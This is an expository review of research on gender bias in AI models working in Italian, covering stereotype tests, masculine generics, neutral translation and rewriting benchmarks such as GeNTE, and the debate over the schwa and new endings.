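HONEST tests whether language models complete sentences about women and men with hurtful words. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) gave models the beginnings of sentences and checked the completions against a list of such words. Across six languages, including Italian, 4.3% of completions were hurtful. When the sentence was about a woman, 9% of completions referred to promiscuity, and when it was about a man, 4% referred to homosexuality. These figures are not specific to Italian. The beginning of each sentence already states the person's gender, so the test measures stereotypes and insults but not whether models default to the masculine.

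*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, December 2025) reports that four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mostly did not complete the sentences when given the test in Italian. After *all'uomo piace* ("the man likes"), the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 often produced "1.1.1.1" or an empty table. The 8-billion version produced hotel listings, and Minerva often produced *La risposta è: A* ("The answer is: A").

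Nissim and colleagues attribute this to safety mechanisms that lead to evasion rather than neutrality. That may explain some of the output, but hotel listings look more like a failure to do the task. Minerva had similar trouble with harmless material. When asked to summarise news articles, it regularly wrote about unrelated celebrities and sometimes gave programming instructions. One could test the safety explanation by having the model complete a sentence that starts with *al gatto piace* ("the cat likes"). If it still lists hotels, safety training is an unlikely cause.

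An earlier study, *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022), had a similar problem. Two models scored very low for hurtful completions because they mostly returned nonsense such as punctuation.

The Italian result shows that these models rarely produced insults in this test. It provides little evidence of which associations they have learned, because a completion like "1.1.1.1", given for both men and women, contains no information about either. Among the few natural completions, Nissim and colleagues cite *istruttrice* ("instructor") after *la bambina è* ("the little girl is") as stereotypical, but Italian grammar requires a feminine form there, and instructor is not an obviously female role.

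### Managers and assistants

*An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of stereotypes in Italian. The study gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences such as *Manager e assistente hanno parlato al telefono perché lei era in ritardo* ("Manager and assistant talked on the phone because she was late"), then asked who was late. All the job titles were epicene nouns without articles, so the grammar did not link the pronoun to either person.

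The researchers used three pairs of jobs in five situations, swapped the pronouns and the order of the jobs, and repeated each prompt 30 times. That gave 3,600 answers. The table shows how often each model matched the pronoun to the senior role.

| Senior and junior role | GPT-4o mini, *lui* | GPT-4o mini, *lei* | Gemini, *lui* | Gemini, *lei* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, assistant | 94% | 3% | 69% | 0% |
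| Head teacher, teacher | 32% | 7% | 36% | 0% |
| Chef, sous-chef | 62% | 11% | 54% | 7% |

Both models often chose the teacher even when the pronoun was *lui*, perhaps because a teacher is more likely than a head to be late or in difficulty. That difference between the roles can't explain the gap between the pronouns, which appears for every pair in both models. A masculine default can't explain the gap either, because the prompt supplies the gender.

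The sentences do not reveal who was late, so the best answer was that we can't tell. The prompt's instruction to answer briefly discouraged this, and more than 98% of responses named one of the roles. Three pairs of jobs are also too few to show whether the models associate women with junior positions in general or with these particular jobs.

Giachino and colleagues worry about the use of such models in hiring, but none of the Italian tests described here had a model write a job advertisement or a reference, or assess a candidate. Assessing a CV is very different from resolving an ambiguous pronoun, because a CV gives the model much more information. Giachino and colleagues mention research in which GPT-4 strongly associated jobs with genders but did not necessarily write biased cover letters.

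### Masculine generics in ordinary answers

A model could have no stereotypes about jobs and still write *gli utenti* ("the users") and *il medico* ("the doctor") in every answer. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, measured this in French, which has similar masculine generics. They built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people and removed prompts that referred to particular men. Six models answered everyday questions and instructions, and software counted the masculine generics. GPT-4o mini checked whether each noun referred to a person, since *facteur* can mean either "postman" or "factor".

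About 28% of the answers contained a masculine generic when the prompt had none, compared with 79% when the prompt had one. Part of this difference probably arises because the two sets of prompts covered different subjects. A question about students is more likely than one about cooking pasta to get an answer that mentions people. When the prompt had no masculine generic, 69% to 76% of the answers that mentioned people contained one.

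A better measure is the share of nouns for people that were masculine generics. It rose from 54–59% in the first set to 77–80% in the second, which suggests that the models did partly follow the user's wording. In answers written by people, which the researchers had only for the first kind of prompt, the shares were 61% and 65%. On those prompts, the models used masculine generics about as much as the French writers did, or slightly less.

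The researchers counted masculine generics but did not compare typically male and female jobs, so these results concern the masculine default. Doyen and Todirascu say that others could adapt the method to any language with grammatical gender, given a suitable list of nouns. In Italian, a noun list would miss masculine adjectives used without a noun, as when a chatbot asks the user *Sei pronto?* ("Are you ready?").

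### Newer models

The chatbots that Giachino and colleagues tested date from 2024, as do the Llama 3.1 models tested in Italian with HONEST. They are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, and it isn't clear in which direction the results would change with newer models. In *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), a test of 24 models in English and 29 other European languages, larger models had stronger gender stereotypes. Among the older models that Ruzzetti and colleagues tested, the score rose with size in the BLOOM and Llama families but generally fell in the XGLM family.

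In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) of the University of Milan-Bicocca tested ten much newer models, but in English. They showed the models phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. The phrases cover stereotypes of both genders, so the test can separate the two kinds of bias. The table converts the published scores for five of the models into the share of imagined writers who were boys, counting each non-binary writer as half.

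| Model | Boys, for typically male phrases | Boys, for typically female phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6 | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 12% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 61% | 16% |

All five models followed the stereotypes, although 3 of the 20 phrases in each group stated the writer's gender, which slightly exaggerates the difference. Gemini and Qwen also leaned towards boys overall, and Mistral towards girls. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed almost no overall lean.

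Bolzoni and Capraro conclude that companies and researchers need to keep auditing models from different developers, since one model's bias does not predict another's. Predicting Italian results from these English ones would be just as risky. A child who writes "I am caring" in English does not reveal their gender, but in Italian the child would write *sono premuroso* (masculine) or *sono premurosa* (feminine). A translator would have to rewrite many of the test's phrases.

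### Pictures from Italian prompts

An image generator asked to draw *il medico* usually has to show a man or a woman, even if the person who wrote the prompt had neither in mind. *Beyond Content* (2025) compared the output of image generators for the same words in different languages. The table groups words for personal traits by the gender of the Italian noun and gives the percentage of images with male figures. Chinese has no grammatical gender, so the Chinese prompts help show whether a change comes from the noun's gender or simply from using a language other than English.

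| Generator and Italian noun | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Italian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux, masculine | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| Ideogram, masculine | 18% | 24% | 70% |
| DALL-E 3, masculine | 51% | 70% | 71% |
| Flux, feminine | 59% | 72% | 76% |
| Ideogram, feminine | 77% | 94% | 64% |
| DALL-E 3, feminine | 50% | 91% | 82% |

With Flux and Ideogram, the masculine noun seems to have overridden a strong tendency to draw women. With DALL-E 3, the Chinese prompts produced almost as many men as the Italian ones, so the rise from 51% to 71% is poor evidence that grammar had an effect.

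Feminine nouns did not consistently reduce the share of men in the images. Ideogram drew fewer men for these nouns in Italian than in English, but Flux and DALL-E 3 drew more. All three models still drew men most of the time.

When a prompt contained a masculine noun, Flux and Ideogram mostly produced pictures of men, so a user who means a person of any gender will get mostly men. Italian readers similarly tend to take a masculine singular as describing a man. Because the user supplied the noun, this is not a masculine default in the programs' own wording.

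## Translating and rewriting Italian without gender marking

A program that writes *il medico* for a doctor of unknown gender could use neutral wording instead. Researchers have tested this in two tasks. In neutral translation, the program must translate an English sentence into Italian without adding a gender. In neutral rewriting, it must remove the masculine or feminine forms from an Italian sentence.

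People can want such a program whether or not they think the masculine is neutral. Even the Accademia della Crusca, which defends the masculine plural, prefers neutral wording in legal texts.

### Techniques for avoiding gender

Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation*, reviewed 30 sets of guidelines on inclusive writing, half of them Italian and half English. These are the techniques that work in Italian:

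| Technique | Masculine wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Epicene noun | *professore* ("professor") | *docente* ("teacher") |
| Collective noun | *gli studi dei professori* ("the professors' offices") | *gli studi del personale docente* ("the teaching staff's offices") |
| Clause with *chi* | *a carico del fruitore* ("at the user's expense") | *a carico di chi fruisce* ("at the expense of whoever uses it") |
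| Passive | *Il richiedente presenta la domanda* ("The applicant files the application") | *La domanda va presentata* ("The application has to be filed") |
| Impersonal verb | *Il candidato decade dal diritto* ("The candidate loses the right") | *Si decade dal diritto* ("One loses the right") |
| Imperative | *Il cittadino deve allegare un documento* ("The citizen must attach a document") | *Allega un documento* ("Attach a document") |
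| Omission | *facilita allo studente diverse operazioni* ("makes several steps easier for the student") | *facilita diverse operazioni* ("makes several steps easier") |

Changing the noun is often not enough. *L'insegnante* ("the teacher") doesn't show the person's gender, but *L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere* ("The teacher is required to answer") still has a masculine participle. The article in *il docente* (also "the teacher") is masculine, so a writer would need something like *ogni docente* ("every teacher"). The Italian guidelines mostly cover nouns, with little on the adjectives, pronouns and verbs that agree with them.

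None of these techniques works for some everyday sentences. "I have never been there" is *Non sono mai stato lì* for a man and *Non sono mai stata lì* for a woman. Piergentili and colleagues suggest *Non ho mai messo piede lì* ("I have never set foot there"), which works because the auxiliary is *avere*. This is fine in conversation, but a program would have to invent a new rewording for each such sentence. For *figlio* ("son" or "child"), they could find only phrases such as *minore a carico* ("dependent minor"), which might suit a tax form but doesn't cover an adult child.

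### When a translation should be neutral

A translator who removed every trace of gender would lose information that the author meant to give. Piergentili and colleagues therefore want the Italian to be neutral only if the English contains no reliable sign of the person's gender, such as "she", "Mr" or "wife". They do not count first names as reliable, since Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

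English masculine words that refer to everyone don't justify masculine wording in Italian either. A sentence about the Earth before "men" appeared should therefore use *esseri umani* ("human beings") in Italian. When it is unclear whether a word such as "fishermen" includes women, the researchers consider neutral wording safest.

They make an exception for people who describe themselves, translating "when I was a freshman" with the masculine *uno studente* because they assume that speakers deliberately choose the words they use for themselves. That assumption is doubtful, since women at American universities commonly call themselves freshmen too.

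*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* introduced the GeNTE test set in 2023 to check whether a program uses gender-neutral Italian in the right places. The set contains 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament. In 750 of them, called Set-N, the English leaves everyone's gender open, so the Italian should be neutral. In the other 750, called Set-G, the English indicates the gender and the Italian should keep it. A program that always or never neutralised gender would get only half the sentences right.

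The word "his" appears in both Set-N and Set-G. A sentence about an accused employer who must prove "his innocence" belongs to Set-N because the employer could be anyone. A sentence thanking Commissioner Byrne for "his cooperation" belongs to Set-G.

Nearly all the original Italian translations (97.2%) used gendered forms, so three professional translators wrote a gender-neutral version of each sentence. All three rewrote the same 200 sentences, and their versions were identical for only about 14% of them.

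The researchers also edited the English so that everyone mentioned in a sentence needs the same wording, either gendered or neutral. This makes scoring easier, but it excludes common sentences that need both, such as one in which a woman thanks colleagues whose gender is unknown.

### Measuring neutrality

Neutral wording is hard to score automatically because a sentence can have many correct neutral translations. The usual test measures how closely a translation matches one that a person wrote. The GeNTE paper checked whether this works for neutral wording by comparing each translation from DeepL and Amazon Translate with both a gendered and a neutral reference. A useful measure should give a neutral translation a higher score against the neutral reference than against the gendered one.

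Hardly any of the translations were originally neutral, so the researchers had to edit the gendered ones by hand. BLEU, which measures overlapping words, identified the neutral translations only about 52% of the time, little better than chance. The best of the three measures tested this way identified them 65–66% of the time. COMET, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, scored neutral translations slightly higher on average against the gendered references.

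The researchers therefore trained a classifier to label Italian sentences as neutral or gendered without a reference translation. They trained it on 380,000 sentences generated by GPT-3.5, a third of them neutral. It correctly labelled 90% of the same DeepL translations and 87% of the Amazon ones.

Later studies mostly use a language model as the judge. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), GPT-4o lists every phrase that refers to people, marks each as masculine, feminine or neutral, and checks it against the English. It then labels the whole translation neutral, correctly gendered or wrongly gendered. A translation with even one masculine adjective does not count as neutral.

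Native speakers labelled 1,000 translations in four languages to test the judge. In Italian, GPT-4o agreed with them 92% of the time, compared with 87% for Qwen 2.5, the best open-weight alternative tested. Both scored lower on an average that gives neutral and gendered sentences equal weight (0.87 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect). A difference of two or three percentage points between programs therefore means little if the judge is the only evidence for it.

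The classifier and the judge can both label a bad translation neutral. For example, *Sono triste* ("I am sad") would count as a neutral translation of "I am happy".

### Prompting GPT-4 for neutral translations

Ordinary translation programs almost never produce neutral wording unless the literal translation happens to be neutral. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), three Italian speakers checked 200 translations of ambiguous GeNTE sentences from each of DeepL, Amazon Translate and GPT-4. Only about 3% were even partly neutral. The prompt given to GPT-4 did not mention gender.

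The researchers then gave GPT-4 three worked examples. One version of the prompt showed a gendered and a neutral translation of each. Another had the model write the ordinary Italian translation, find the gendered words and replace them. A third started from the English words likely to become gendered in Italian.

Between 65% and 70% of the translations were now fully neutral, and about 15% were partly neutral. The result hardly changed when the examples contained none of the nouns in the test, so GPT-4 wasn't just copying solutions from the examples.

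The quality of the wording was more mixed. With the best prompts, the raters considered more than 60% of the neutral versions good but had reservations about another 20–30%, for example when "actors" in a policy field became just *persone* ("people").

The raters almost always agreed on whether a translation was neutral, but only moderately on whether it was acceptable. For example, GPT-4 translated "journalists" as *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo* ("people who work in journalism") and then used *persone* again for human rights activists. Two raters merely disliked the repetition. The third rejected the translation, partly because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist.

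All the sentences came from Set-N, so the study didn't show whether a model prompted this way would also neutralise a sentence about a particular woman. GPT-4 was also slightly worse than DeepL and Amazon at ordinary translation. Newer models have long since replaced that version of GPT-4, so both results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Recognising ambiguity without producing neutral Italian

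*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* tested five open-weight models on both halves of GeNTE and extended the test set to Spanish, German and Greek as mGeNTE. The models had to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. This separates two causes of failure, since a model may label a neutral sentence as gendered, or label it correctly and still use the masculine in the translation.

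The models were good at the labelling. Their scores for Italian, averaged over the two labels, were:

| Model | Labelling score for Italian (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 |

They also consistently kept the correct gender when the English stated it. But they were much worse at producing neutral translations, and Italian and Greek had the lowest success rates of the four languages. The Greek result fits the models' generally weaker translations into Greek. The Italian result is more surprising because their Italian was otherwise about as good as their Spanish and German.

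Models often wrote a gendered translation right after writing the label "neutral". In many combinations of model and language, this happened more than half the time. Larger models generally did better, especially when the prompt included advice on neutral techniques.

The researchers then estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen, the best model. The task description had the most influence on the label. The English sentence had little, although words such as "he" and "her" had some effect. The researchers conclude that Qwen labels a sentence neutral unless it detects a gendered word. This works well for most of GeNTE, but it would fail on the example of the accused employer and "his innocence".

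The neutral examples and the advice on techniques contributed most to the neutral translations. The label contributed about the same amount whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered, so writing "neutral" seems to have had little effect on whether the translation that followed was neutral. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is limited because it measures influence on the whole translation, although gender may affect only a few of its words.

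One likely reason for the gap is that recognising that a gender is left open takes only one decision, while writing a neutral Italian sentence may require a new noun, a new verb and a different structure. The models also always output the most likely words, which makes rare neutral phrases less likely to appear.

### Rewriting Italian sentences

*Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of neutral rewriting in Italian. It uses the 750 gendered Italian translations from Set-N. One is *Spero di essere stato chiaro su questo punto* ("I hope I have been clear on this point"), in which *stato* and *chiaro* are masculine. The professional's neutral version is *Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza questo punto* ("I hope I have expressed this point clearly").

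The researchers tested eleven language models with four prompts, a short one and a long one, each in Italian and English. The short prompt asked for neutral language, and the long one also listed techniques and things to avoid. All four included the same eight examples.

The researchers also tested Inclusively, the only program designed for this task in Italian. They report that Greco and colleagues built it by training IT5, an Italian language model, to rewrite formal texts. It rewrites sentences without a prompt and has 0.78 billion parameters, far fewer than the other models. People can download the program, but its training and test data are not public.

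The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each rewritten sentence was neutral. To check that the meaning was preserved, they used BERTScore, which matches each word or part of a word in one sentence with the most similar one in the other and averages the similarities. The professional rewordings averaged 93.3, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Neutral sentences, average of four prompts | Neutral sentences, best prompt | Average BERTScore |
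|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.1% | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4% | 57.2% | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.8% | 54.7% | 92.8 |
| Phi 4 14B | 48.0% | 50.3% | 91.2 |
| Inclusively | 38.8% | – | 96.4 |
| LLaMAntino 8B | 38.1% | 46.5% | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.4% | 34.7% | 96.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.4% | 33.5% | 96.1 |
| Velvet 14B | 31.0% | 34.3% | 89.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 32.4% | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 25.6% | 97.0 |
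| Minerva 7B | 21.8% | 22.8% | 88.3 |

GPT-4.1 was far ahead of the other models. With the short English prompt, it neutralised 89.07% of the sentences with a BERTScore of 93.21, almost the same as the professionals' average. With the other three prompts, it neutralised only 74–75%. Across the models, neither the length nor the language of the prompt made a consistent difference, so anyone using one would have to try several prompts.

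LLaMAntino, Velvet and Minerva, all designed or adapted for Italian, left most sentences gendered and changed the meaning more than most of the other models did. The three smaller Qwen models have very high BERTScores because they barely changed the sentences. A program that returned every sentence unchanged would score 100. Inclusively also seems to have made few changes.

The researchers treat any average BERTScore above 87.9 as within the normal human range, because that is one standard deviation below the professionals' average. This threshold is lenient because the standard deviation describes how much individual sentences vary, whereas a model's score is an average over all 750. A translator whose whole output averaged 89, as Llama 3.3's did, would be noticeably less faithful than these professionals.

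GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o judge are also both from OpenAI and may share some blind spots. Shared blind spots are unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 25-point lead over Llama 3.3, but human ratings of a sample would have made the result more reliable. The models tested are now well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Training smaller models to rewrite

GPT-4.1 runs only on OpenAI's servers, which could be a problem for a public office that handles confidential documents. Piergentili and colleagues therefore trained six smaller models that can do the same job on an organisation's own computers. They reused the artificial sentences from the GeNTE classifier, which gave them 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences.

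A classifier needs only the right label for each sentence, so other differences between the two sentences in a pair didn't matter. They do matter for rewriting, because a model trained on such pairs learns to change the content too. The researchers therefore made a second version of the data with only the better-matched half, the 81,389 pairs with a BERTScore at or above the median.

With all the pairs, all six models neutralised more sentences than Inclusively did, and four beat Llama 3.3's best result of 57.2%, although they were a fifth to a ninth of its size. But their BERTScores fell considerably, and the researchers found that the models now added unrelated content.

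Training on the better-matched half kept the BERTScores within the range the researchers consider human. But neutrality improved much less, and LLaMAntino and Phi 4 neutralised fewer sentences than they did before any extra training.

The filter probably removed some of the most useful examples. Turning *Tutti i senatori sono stati informati* into *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* changes nearly every word, so a good pair like this could easily score below one that changes a single noun. A model trained on the remaining pairs would learn to make only small changes.

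Piergentili and colleagues suspect that the models trained on the filtered half of the pairs also learned to score well on BERTScore in particular. They compared it with BARTScore, another automatic measure of similarity. The two measures ranked the rewritten sentences in a very similar order for models trained on all the pairs (a rank correlation of 0.91), but less so for those trained on the filtered half (0.68).

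That is weak evidence, because nearly all the sentences from the second group had high scores on both measures. When scores are close together, small differences can change their ranking even if the measures broadly agree. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

Better data would probably help more. The researchers call for high-quality pairs written for this purpose, because neither the full set of artificial pairs nor the filtered half produced a model as good as GPT-4.1.

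### The Gender-Fair Generation challenge

In December 2024, Frenda and colleagues published the Gender-Fair Generation challenge, which combines several kinds of test. It uses GeNTE, Neo-GATE (a test set for new endings) and the annotated documents from the University of Brescia.

| Task | What the model does | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Lists the gendered expressions in an Italian text | 3,011 |
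| Reformulation | Rewrites Italian with neutral wording or the schwa | 2,806 |
| Translation | Translates English with neutral wording or the schwa | 2,341 |

In the detection task, a model might have to find *degli iscritti* ("of those enrolled") and *tutti gli altri studenti* ("all the other students") in a sentence about attendance. The score measures how similar the model's list of phrases is to the annotators' list, so a model that leaves out the article still gets some credit. Partial credit makes sense because the annotators often divided the same phrase differently.

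The scores for neutral wording are easier to cheat. In the reformulation task, the GeNTE classifier checks only whether the answer is neutral, so a program that replied to every sentence with the same unrelated neutral sentence would get full marks. In the translation task, the classifier doesn't check whether a gendered translation has the right gender, so a masculine form referring to a woman counts as correct. The later studies with BERTScore and the three-label judge address these two problems.

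The challenge is part of CALAMITA, a collection of 22 tests of Italian that Nissim and colleagues ran on four open-weight models: Minerva, ANITA (an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMAntino), and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

The 2025 rewriting study gives a good idea of how three of these models handle neutral reformulation, because it uses the same GeNTE sentences as the challenge and a short Italian prompt with the challenge's own instruction. With that prompt, Minerva neutralised 21% of the sentences, the smaller Llama 27% and LLaMAntino 29%. GPT-4o judged the outputs, and the challenge's classifier might give somewhat different figures.

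Minerva's poor result may have little to do with gender. The model may struggle with instructions of any kind, including those to rewrite a sentence. In CALAMITA, it also answered only 51.5% of true-or-false questions from the Italian driving test correctly, about the same as guessing.

### What neutral wording costs

Gender-neutral Italian tends to be slightly longer. In Set-N, the ordinary translations average 24.7 words and the professionals' neutral versions average 27.0, an increase of 9%. Some techniques, such as omission, make a sentence shorter.

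Loss of detail is a more serious drawback. *Pescatori* ("fishermen") names an occupation, but *le persone che pescavano* ("the people who were fishing"), which Piergentili and colleagues offer as a neutral version, could also include people fishing for pleasure. Several other standard techniques have side effects too. *La domanda va presentata* ("the application must be submitted") no longer shows who must apply, which may matter in a regulation, and *Allega un documento* ("attach a document") addresses the reader with the informal *tu*.

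Readers may still prefer the neutral version. In a survey in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, 98 people compared gendered and neutral translations of the same English sentences. They preferred the neutral one in 42.5% of answers and the gendered one in 21%, and considered the two equally good in the rest. They accepted slightly longer rewordings but were less keen on neutral versions that changed the meaning or tone. They also thought neutral wording was more suitable for formal situations.

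The researchers suspect that some participants were expressing general support for inclusive language. The survey is therefore better evidence that neutral translations can be acceptable than that most Italians would choose them.

Neutral wording can also hide women when gender is the point of the sentence. The translators also wrote neutral versions of Set-G for comparison. In one Set-G sentence, a speaker says that "we women" suffer most in war zones. The neutral versions replace "we women" with *le persone come me* ("people like me"), *noi esseri umani* ("we human beings") or a *tipologia di persone* ("type of people"). For another sentence, which mentions a woman whose sister is a Commissioner, one translator made the sister a close relative and the other two gave up.

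A good system would leave such sentences alone. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, the models usually did so when translating. But the rewriting study used only sentences that needed neutral wording, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would turn *la ministra* into *membro del governo* ("member of the government") if asked to neutralise a whole document.

Ducoli and colleagues found that readers guess a person's gender from stereotypes even when a sentence is perfectly neutral. An employer who wants more women to picture themselves as lorry drivers may therefore do better to use paired masculine and feminine forms.

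## New endings such as the schwa and the treatment of non-binary people

Neutral wording is easiest in formal texts, but non-binary people also have to talk about themselves in everyday ones, and both the masculine and the feminine may be wrong for them. A speaker can avoid both by using the schwa, as in this example from Frenda and colleagues: *mi hanno portatə all'ospedale e sono rimastə lì* ("they took me to the hospital and I stayed there").

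In English, a non-binary person can ask to be called "they". The Accademia della Crusca pointed out in 2021 that Italian has no neuter pronoun and that *loro* ("they") cannot refer to one person. The Catholic news site La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana quoted this opinion in *Come rivolgersi ad un non "binario"?* (2021). A new pronoun would not solve much, because the participle would still need an ending.

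The academy suggested working with the forms Italian already has. A speaker can say *Alex è qui* ("Alex is here") instead of *Alex è arrivato* ("Alex has arrived", with a masculine ending), but has to find another neutral wording for the next sentence. Piergentili and colleagues add that neutral wording hides a person's gender, while some people choose a new ending because it openly expresses who they are.

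### The forms in use

The table shows a sentence that means "My German friend has left". Five of its six words change.

| Ending | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Masculine | Il mio amico tedesco è partito |
| Feminine | La mia amica tedesca è partita |
| Asterisk | L\* mi\* amic\* tedesc\* è partit\* |
| At sign | L@ mi@ amic@ tedesc@ è partit@ |
| *-u* | Lu miu amicu tedescu è partitu |
| Schwa | Lə miə amicə tedescə è partitə |

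Manera (2022) also lists *ragazzx*, *ragazz_* and a version of *ragazzo* or *ragazza* ("boy" or "girl") with a blank space at the end.

The schwa is the International Phonetic Alphabet symbol for the vowel at the end of *Napule*, the Neapolitan name for Naples. According to the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato's *Si chiama schwa e serve a indicare corpi e storie* (2022), people proposed it "from below" as a pronounceable alternative to the asterisk. The ending *-u* is also easy to pronounce, but it is already masculine in Sicilian.

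### Unsettled rules

No authority has set rules for using the schwa, so anyone who wants to use it consistently has to make many small decisions. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) wrote a set of rules for their experiments in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, drawing on guides by people who promote the schwa.

Writers disagree about the plural. Some use *ə* for one person and *ɜ* for several. *Sulla proposta di creazione di un nuovo genere in italiano* (Carosella, 2023) discusses this system as a proposal for a new gender. Mainardi and colleagues use *ə* for both and mark the difference with the article, so *lə maestrə* means "the teacher" and *ə maestrə* means "the teachers". Where there is no article, the number may be unclear. For example, *metterli in guardia* ("to put them on their guard") becomes *metterlə in guardia*, which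 could refer to one person or to many.

The schwa also needs pronunciation rules, because Italian spelling uses the vowel after a *c* or *g* to show whether the consonant is hard or soft, and the schwa doesn't show this. Mainardi and colleagues make the *c* of *amicə* hard and keep an *i* in *saggiə* ("wise person") to show that the *g* is soft. Their pronoun *ləi*, which replaces *lui* and *lei*, may be harder to say because the schwa is stressed.

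Some nouns have no single stem that can take the new ending. For *autore* and *autrice* ("author"), Mainardi and colleagues choose *autorə*, the masculine with its last letter changed. They treat *studente* as an epicene noun and write *lə studente*, whereas Piergentili and colleagues write *studentə*. For pairs such as *fratello* and *sorella* ("brother" and "sister"), Mainardi and colleagues found no shared solution.

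### The public quarrel

The argument became national news after a commission that assesses candidates for university teaching used the schwa in its official minutes. The linguist Massimo Arcangeli started a petition against the symbol, and Marazzini, then president of the Crusca, signed it in a personal capacity. The novelist Michela Murgia replied with a mock petition from the "Senate of the Academy of the Five Cereals", a joke on the Crusca's name, which means "bran".

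Supporters want a form that recognises non-binary people. The Centro per la Riforma dello Stato adds that some people do not think a person's gender is always relevant. But even Vera Gheno, whom many Italians regard as the schwa's champion, said in an interview with La Nazione (2022) that she was not a great fan of it. She sympathised with people who wanted to be visible in the language, but also saw the form's defects.

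In *Lo “schwa” al vaglio della linguistica*, Robustelli objects that new endings are a different kind of change from feminine job titles. *Ministra* follows an existing Italian rule, while *prontə* ("ready") adds a third option to the grammar. This is a good reason to expect slow and patchy adoption. Thornton, who studied the schwa in books from the publisher effequ, likewise asks whether speakers can deliberately change a language's grammar.

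Marazzini points out that even the commission's minutes were inconsistent, combining masculine articles with nouns in *-ə*. He concludes that the schwa is mainly a symbol of identity and belonging. That may be true of a greeting at the top of an email, but it is less convincing when a non-binary person writes *sono stancə* ("I am tired") and needs some ending for the adjective.

Other critics think the whole effort is misdirected. VareseNews' *Le idiozie del linguaggio inclusivo* (2023) argues that men's dominance is a problem of jobs, offices and pay, not of grammar. ProVersi's *Il maschile esteso è un neutro di fatto* presents the argument that the masculine plural, unlike paired forms, already includes people who are neither men nor women.

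That argument holds at most for groups. It does not extend to Alex, because the Crusca itself generally rejects the masculine singular as a neutral form. The schwa may suit Alex better than a mixed group, because many readers in the photograph experiment took the plural *lə candidatə* to mean only non-binary people.

Critics also worry that an unfamiliar letter might slow down dyslexic readers, and that a screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind people, might skip the symbol or say "asterisk" in the middle of a sentence. These concerns are reasonable, but the effects probably depend on the symbol and the software. Researchers could measure both effects by giving people the same text with and without new endings.

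Supporters and opponents of the schwa accuse each other of imposing their preferences. The schwa spread from queer communities rather than starting as an official rule. But a candidate who receives official minutes written with it has no choice about the forms used, and neither does a non-binary pupil whose school uses only the masculine and feminine.

### The Crusca and the education ministry

The Accademia della Crusca has consistently opposed these endings in official writing. In September 2021 it advised against the asterisk in laws and public notices, where it could confuse many readers, and in anything meant to be read aloud. In its March 2023 reply to the appeal court, it firmly excluded both the asterisk and the schwa from legal writing. It objected that a minority, "however well intentioned", had introduced them artificially. It also noted that dialects with a schwa do not systematically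 lose the difference between masculine and feminine.

In the same reply, the academy distinguishes public bodies from individuals and asks for the greatest possible freedom in family, humorous and artistic language. It has therefore not tried to stop people from using the schwa with friends, though it does not regard the form as correct Italian.

The Ministero dell'istruzione e del merito, Italy's education ministry, relied on these opinions in a note to schools on 21 March 2025, *Chiarimento circa l'uso del simbolo grafico dell'asterisco (\*) o dello schwa (ə)*. Some schools had used the asterisk or schwa in official communications. The ministry recommended that they follow the rules of Italian for correctness and clarity. It also mentioned accessibility but gave no evidence about it. The note sets no penalty and does not cover pupils' own writing.

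Public accounts of the note were stronger than its text. VareseNews' *Il Ministero dell’Istruzione vieta l’uso di asterisco (\*) e schwa* (2025) reported a ban and quoted wording that does not appear in the note. Fratelli d’Italia, Giorgia Meloni's party, also spoke of banned symbols in *Scuola, stop a schwa e asterischi, governo tutela la lingua italiana*, and welcomed the decision as a brake on "gender and woke" ideologies.

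The right output from software therefore depends on the user and the text. A program that writes a school's letters should avoid the schwa if the school follows the ministry's advice, while a chatbot talking to a non-binary user may have to use it in every reply.

### How Neo-GATE scores new endings

Neo-GATE, which Piergentili and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a program can translate English into Italian with new endings. It has 841 test sentences and another 100 for developing prompts. None of the English sentences reveals anyone's gender.

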